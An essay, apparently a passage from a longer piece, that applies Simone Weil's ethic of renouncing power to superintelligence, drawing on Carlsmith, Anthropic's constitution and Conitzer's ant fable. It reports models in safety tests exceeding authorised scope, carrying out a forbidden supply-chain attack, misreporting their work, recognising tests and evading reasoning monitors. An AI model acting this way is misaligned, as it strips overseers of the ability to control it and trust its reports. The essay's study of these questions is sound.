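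Yudkowsky wanted people to be free to steer their own futures by their own strength, whereas Weil wanted them to be free so that they could consent to stop being the centre of the world. She would also have asked who agreed to the new rules. A superintelligence that rewrote the conditions of everyone's life would have exercised absolute power, even if it did so only once and then retired. A reader commenting on *Free to Optimize* objected that rules that suited human beings might be so complicated that only an intelligence could run them. People would then live under an alien mind after all, and Weil's complaint about algebra would apply to the whole world.

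Other writers want the superintelligence to stay in charge. Carlsmith discusses an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander calls for a "Gardener" over the entire universe. Alexander argues that unrestrained competition rewards whoever will sacrifice everything else for power, and will eventually destroy all that people value. He admits that central control risks producing a Stalin. Carlsmith notes that on a simple version of this view, a murderous AI is at fault for its values but not for wanting to rule, and we would like to rule in its place. Weil would have rejected this view, because her test for false gods condemns commanding wherever one can, whatever the commander values. Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He shares the old suspicion of people who seek power, but thinks that strength has good uses, such as curing diseases and defeating the Nazis. Weil could accept both examples, since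 neither requires anyone to go on ruling afterwards.

Elsewhere in the series, Carlsmith turns to *The Abolition of Man*, in which C. S. Lewis imagines a small group of "conditioners" who can decide the values of every later generation. Lewis contrasted old birds teaching young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. Weil distinguished in much the same way between showing people something and forcing a reading on them. Lewis also thought that rule is tyranny unless one moral law stands above both rulers and ruled, and Weil similarly looked for a law that binds both. Carlsmith finds Lewis's reasoning often sloppy but takes the worry seriously, because people who build an AI have to give it some values. They cannot ask its consent first, since there is nobody to ask until they have shaped it. Weil's rule about reading therefore cannot apply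 to making an AI in the way it applies to people who already exist. At most, it implies that the makers should shape an AI as old birds teach their young, rather than for purposes it knows nothing about.

Engineers might also get restraint without relying on virtue, by building only systems with narrow goals. A system designed to find a cure for one cancer gains little from controlling the world, while one designed to make the world as good as possible could always use more control. Building only narrow systems would serve Weil's purpose of keeping any single will from dominating everyone else. It would not be abdication, because a system without the goal of ruling gives nothing up. Such a system might also fail to help the man in the ditch, since he is not part of its task.

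The most detailed of these proposals comes from Anthropic, which has to train its AI now. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document describing the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the document, which Anthropic uses in training while admitting that Claude may not always live up to it. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even risky ones. It should change minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. People may depend on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so someone who wants code need not sit through a programming lesson. Anthropic also insists that an unhelpful answer is never automatically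 safe, which applies Weil's point about the thirsty man to a commercial setting.

Weil's just man declines to command. The document adds that Claude should refuse to help others seize power illegitimately, which Weil's account of the strong person leaves out. In the past, people who seized power this way needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. AI could make those soldiers and officials unnecessary, so Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a project needs, and to refuse its help even if Anthropic is the one asking. This refusal may matter more than declining to command while AI systems still take instructions from people.

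Anthropic's approach differs most from Weil's in who enforces the restraint. In Weil's ethic, the weaker party depends entirely on the stronger one's goodness, and republican theorists object that people in that position are not free. Anthropic asks Claude, for the present, not to undermine legitimate human efforts to stop or correct it, even when it is confident that it is right, because its values may contain mistakes it cannot see. The company accepts the ugly consequence that Claude should not undermine this oversight even to prevent someone else's biological weapons attack. Weil thought non-violence was no good unless it was effective, so she would have found this hard to accept. But people who can switch a machine off can refuse it without depending on its kindness. At present Anthropic holds much of that power over Claude, and most of the people whose lives Claude affects never agreed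 to the arrangement.

The persuasion study shows another gap in the constitution, which tells Claude to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks with so many people at once. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a version of Claude to raise money for Save the Children from people who had just received a £1 bonus. It increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers from a fundraising firm increased it by about 7 pence. The researchers had told Claude to use concrete facts about what donations achieve, which the constitution allows. Claude was promoting the researchers' views, so a rule about its own views did not protect the donors. Save the Children is a good cause, but other people may give Claude similar instructions for different causes.

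## Where does the comparison between God and a superintelligence fail?

Weil asked people to refrain from ruling because God refrains, so her ethic applies to a superintelligence only insofar as the machine resembles God in relevant ways. Most of the differences between them change what the ethic would require, but it still applies. The most serious problem arises if the machine understands so much more than people that they cannot tell what they are accepting or refusing.

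### People already exist

People would go on existing even if a superintelligence took over the government, the banks and the police, so Weil's argument that creatures need room to exist gives the superintelligence no reason to hold back. Her objection to the Athenians at Melos is more applicable because the Melians, like people today, already existed before the more powerful party arrived. In *Gravity and Grace*, Weil also described a way of imitating God that does not involve creating anything. She imagined writing to someone she loved and deciding in advance what he was bound to reply. She wrote that we imitate God's renunciation when we accept that people are "other than the creatures of our imagination".

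This temptation would be much stronger for a superintelligence, because it might predict people's answers so well that asking them seemed a waste of time. But if it correctly foresees that a widow will agree to sell her house, and sells the house before she has said anything, it has still acted without her agreement.

A superintelligence's reason for restraint allows much more contact with people than God's does. Weil thought God's unveiled presence would dissolve us, but a conversation with a superintelligence would not. It could constantly teach, warn and treat the sick, as long as people could tell it to stop. It would therefore have less excuse than an absent God for failing to save someone from drowning.

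### Other powers fill the space

When Weil's God gives up command, impartial necessity governs in his place. Nobody can take over his position, because no king or company can change when water freezes. A superintelligence that declined to run a country would leave the position open to ministers, generals, rival companies and other AI systems. According to Weil's own law of power, they would expand into it. If one company's AI had 1% of the world's computing power and doubled its share every year while everyone else held back, it would have 64% after six years.

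God's abdication had a similar result, since the Athenians at Melos were using a freedom he had left them. But Athens had rivals, and it lost the war to Sparta twelve years later. A superintelligence with most of the world's computers might have no rival that could defeat it.

Weil did not think good people should leave power to whoever wants it most. In the chapter "Social Harmony", she wrote that we cannot expect people without grace to be just, so society needs an arrangement in which injustices punish one another. She thought that only a balance of forces reduces force to nothing. She compared a good state to a rudder, which corrects the first loss of balance with light pressure at the right moment. A superintelligence could act in the same way, for example by warning a parliament that a general was planning a coup, refusing to help him, or helping a country whose stronger neighbour was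 about to invade.

The superintelligence then has a duty to help prevent others from ruling by force, as well as a duty not to rule. The added duty is dangerous because a machine that could stop any coup could also carry one out. If it decided that the safest course was to disable every rival before the rival grew strong, it would itself be ruling everyone by force. Weil's best safeguard is her principle that whoever restores a balance must be ready to change sides, which rules out a permanent alliance with the country or company that built the machine. Several such systems under different owners might be safer than one, although they could also collude.

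### Nobody can take a machine's goodness for granted

Weil identified God with goodness itself, so for her a malicious God would not have been God, and she never had to ask whether he was secretly planning to seize power. Developers cannot assume that an AI is good, and their tests have given conflicting results.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it launched in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permission. Astra never went beyond the authorised target, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

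The UK government's AI Security Institute ranked the two models the other way round in a different test. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed a forbidden supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes worked out that an action was outside the permitted scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran the test without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The figures therefore don't measure how often Astra would carry out such attacks in ordinary use, but they show how much a judgement of a model's restraint can depend on the test.

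On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. This is some evidence that testing can work, since OpenAI acted on the fault before the public had the model.

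OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's safety report. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

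A model that recognises tests is hard to judge by its behaviour in them. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. The speaker who tells the story suspects that anyone would do the same. To find out whether a superintelligence was truly holding back, testers would have to convince it that, like the shepherd, it could take over unseen. Its good behaviour would prove little if it saw through the pretence, but if the opportunity were real, it could take over and leave no chance for another test.

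Weil trusted God without checking on him, but she did not trust human rulers. "We must always consider men in power as dangerous things," she wrote. A superintelligence deserves the same suspicion. Her requirements still describe how it should behave, but it would also have to let outsiders confirm that it was holding back, and stop it if it wasn't.

Outsiders need a lot of access to do this. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

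This difference also changes what abdication should mean. On the milder reading of Weil, God keeps the power he leaves unused, which need not worry believers because he is good. People would be safer if a superintelligence could not take back the power it gave up.

### Is trained selflessness free?

Weil thought that only the person who has an "I" can give it up, and that nothing is worse than having others destroy it from outside. Engineers change an AI without waiting for it to surrender anything. In reinforcement learning, they score its behaviour and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions and use this method to reward correct behaviour. If a system has a self, and training removes its wishes without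 its agreement, its makers are doing something close to what Weil condemned.

On the other hand, a self can be destroyed only if it already exists. If training formed the system's character from the beginning, there may never have been an earlier self that resisted and lost. Parents teach their children to share long before the children can agree to it, and we do not say that they have destroyed a selfish person. If the system has no self at all, it has no "I" that it could surrender or that anyone could destroy. It is then more like matter, which Weil admired for obeying God perfectly. She wrote that it would be better to be "mud which obeys God" than to be like God.

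The comparison with children is weaker if the system can never question its upbringing. A daughter can grow up, decide that her parents made her too obliging, and change. Developers could come closer to this by asking a trained system whether it objects to what they have made of it, and by acting on its objections. But the answers would come from a system they had trained. Weil wrote that when slaves persuade themselves that they obey gladly, their devotion deceives the master too. Developers who read that their system is content could be deceived in the same way. It is also possible that training made those sentences likely and that nobody is there to be content or unhappy.

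A trained machine's restraint may not count as decreation, since the machine may never have had a will to give up. The requirements about how to treat people still apply, because the filter it fitted works equally well either way for the town that voted against the water treatment. If the machine does have a self, Weil's ethic also gives its makers duties towards it, starting with not forcing it to give up that self.

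Restraint learned in training may also fail to carry over to new situations. Weil noticed that a profession can give ordinary people virtues at work that would make them heroes or saints if they showed them everywhere. She attributed this to the power of society, and called conformity "an imitation of grace". A firefighter who walks into burning buildings may be afraid to contradict a relative. Similarly, an AI that has learned to ask permission before deleting files may not ask before doing something that nobody thought of during its training.

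### Obedience to whom?

Weil called obedience the supreme virtue, but she reserved unconditional obedience for God, so her praise of it doesn't support building an AI that always does as its developer tells it. She most feared that people would instead obey the Great Beast, whether it took the form of a nation, a party or a church. Nothing seems evil to those who serve it, she wrote, "except failure in its service". An AI that did whatever its developer or government wanted would fit this description. If a ministry told it to list people to deport, it could find fault with its work only if it had left someone off the list.

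An AI that claimed to obey God or goodness directly would be no safer. Weil thought nobody could be certain of what God commands, and an AI that had this certainty could overrule any parliament and see nothing wrong in doing so.

Weil left some room between these extremes. In "Social Harmony" she wrote that people should obey only the law or a man, and that the man's sole majesty should come from his oath. She called obedience to someone without legitimate authority a nightmare. This would support an AI that follows the law and takes instructions from people whom the law also binds. But her idea of legitimacy is hard to apply to a technology company, because she thought legitimacy required religion and a sense that things have always been so.

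Carrying out an order is also different from letting somebody stop you. A conscientious objector can refuse to fire a rifle and still let the police arrest him. An AI could refuse to write the deportation list, tell the ministry it was refusing, and let the ministry switch it off. Refusing would keep it from serving the Beast, and accepting the shutdown would protect people if it had mistaken its own preferences for the will of God.

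The ministry could then install a more obedient system, so the machine's refusal would protect people only if the law also restrained its owners. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Whatever the merits of his case, such oversight would make the developer accountable to someone else, which an AI's loyalty to its developer cannot do.

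### The humans who served the ants

Weil's God still comes to anyone who consents, but a machine that withdraws is simply gone, so its restraint can easily turn into neglect.

OpenAI has already met a small version of this problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding what the company calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

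The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a much harder version in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and he writes short memoirs by these humans. In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the colonies, kill anteaters, and study disease in their spare time. When a fungus strikes, they soon identify it, but they keep helping the ants only in the usual ways, and many colonies collapse. The humans then have fewer bridges to build and more time for study. In another memoir, they may use their knowledge, but only through actions the ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the others, but they can't use an antifungal drug because no ant could understand it, and again many colonies die.

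The humans in Conitzer's fable do not choose to abstain, since the terms of their service forbid them to do more. Conitzer is also writing about how hard it would be to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, not about whether it should hold back. But the ants would die of the fungus whether the humans chose not to help or were forbidden to. The fable also shows how hard it can be to meet two of Weil's requirements together, that the strong should answer urgent need and that they should let the weak refuse. The Samaritan could meet both with a thirsty man, who knows what water is. Ants can neither accept nor refuse an antifungal drug, so the humans must either treat the colonies without consent or let them die.

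In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants *would* want if they understood. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that the ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, and engineers start work on the spaceships. The council has done what Weil warned against by replacing the real ants with imagined ones, though it is hard to see how else it could have answered the question.

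The best reply is that people can consent to many things they don't understand. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can agree to an operation, because she knows what it is to be ill and to get well, and she can ask how earlier patients fared. A superintelligence could often describe its remedies by their results, try them on volunteers first, and prefer those that people could undo. Conitzer doubts that AI will surpass us by a small enough margin for us to keep giving useful input, and points out that after a century we still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. But people can decide whether to buy a phone, which relies on quantum physics, without understanding the physics.

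If we couldn't understand even the results, Weil's requirements would conflict, and she offers no way to choose between them. Doctors treat an unconscious stranger without asking because he will die if they wait and can speak for himself when he wakes. A superintelligence could reasonably do the same in an emergency, as long as the rescue left people free to refuse further help. But Conitzer's ants will never be able to speak for themselves, and a superintelligence that saw people the same way would have an excuse to rule them forever.

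### A ruler people choose, or a tool

It may be better not to build a superintelligence that has the power to rule and must keep declining to use it. People could instead ask one to govern, which Weil's ethic allows if they freely consent. An elected superintelligence could settle questions that no household can settle alone, such as how to share a river between two countries. It could also stop generals and rival systems from taking the place that its abdication would leave empty. If it governed well, fewer people would die of neglect.

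A constitution could put some things beyond a superintelligence's reach, although fixed limits can become less suitable over time. In one of the memoirs, Conitzer's humans may do anything except change the ants' surroundings, because the Ant Hill is sacred. They cover Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases and meteorites. The ants are safe, but they never learn that other planets exist, and the rule forbids taking them to one even if they would have liked it.

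It would also be hard to keep people's consent free. *Alignment is the problem of God's love* suggests that a wise AI might hide its influence, or even its existence, to spare human pride, but people can't consent to a ruler they don't know about. Even if the AI ruled openly, people would have to be able to dismiss it. After thirty years of excellent government by AI, nobody might remember how to run the waterworks, and dismissing it would then risk a cholera outbreak. To keep the choice real, the AI's term would have to be limited, and human officials would have to keep doing much of the work.

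The alternative is to build only tools that answer questions and never act on their own. Like narrow systems, they would have no power to renounce, and nobody would have to trust their character as much. Conitzer has a memoir about this case too, in which the humans may inform the ants but not intervene. The humans learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants cannot escape a predator even when they know where it is. The humans cannot explain disease to the ants, who are helpless against the fungus. Human beings would probably do much better than the ants, because a chemist can follow instructions for making a drug. The town's engineers could likewise take advice about the water and leave the decision to the voters.

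Conitzer thinks a tool might not remain one. It might try to acquire more computers to answer better, and people might give in to the temptation to let it act. Even if it stayed a tool, its owner could ask it how to defeat everyone else.

As long as nobody can reliably verify a machine's restraint, a tool whose owners answer to the law still seems safer. But if only tools were built, the companies and governments that could build something stronger would have to renounce that power themselves, and they would feel the gravity that Weil described. OpenAI scrapped its October launch over safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, during a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers. By then OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and cut off internet access during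 training, but a company that built only tools would have to hold back for much longer, even while its rivals did not.
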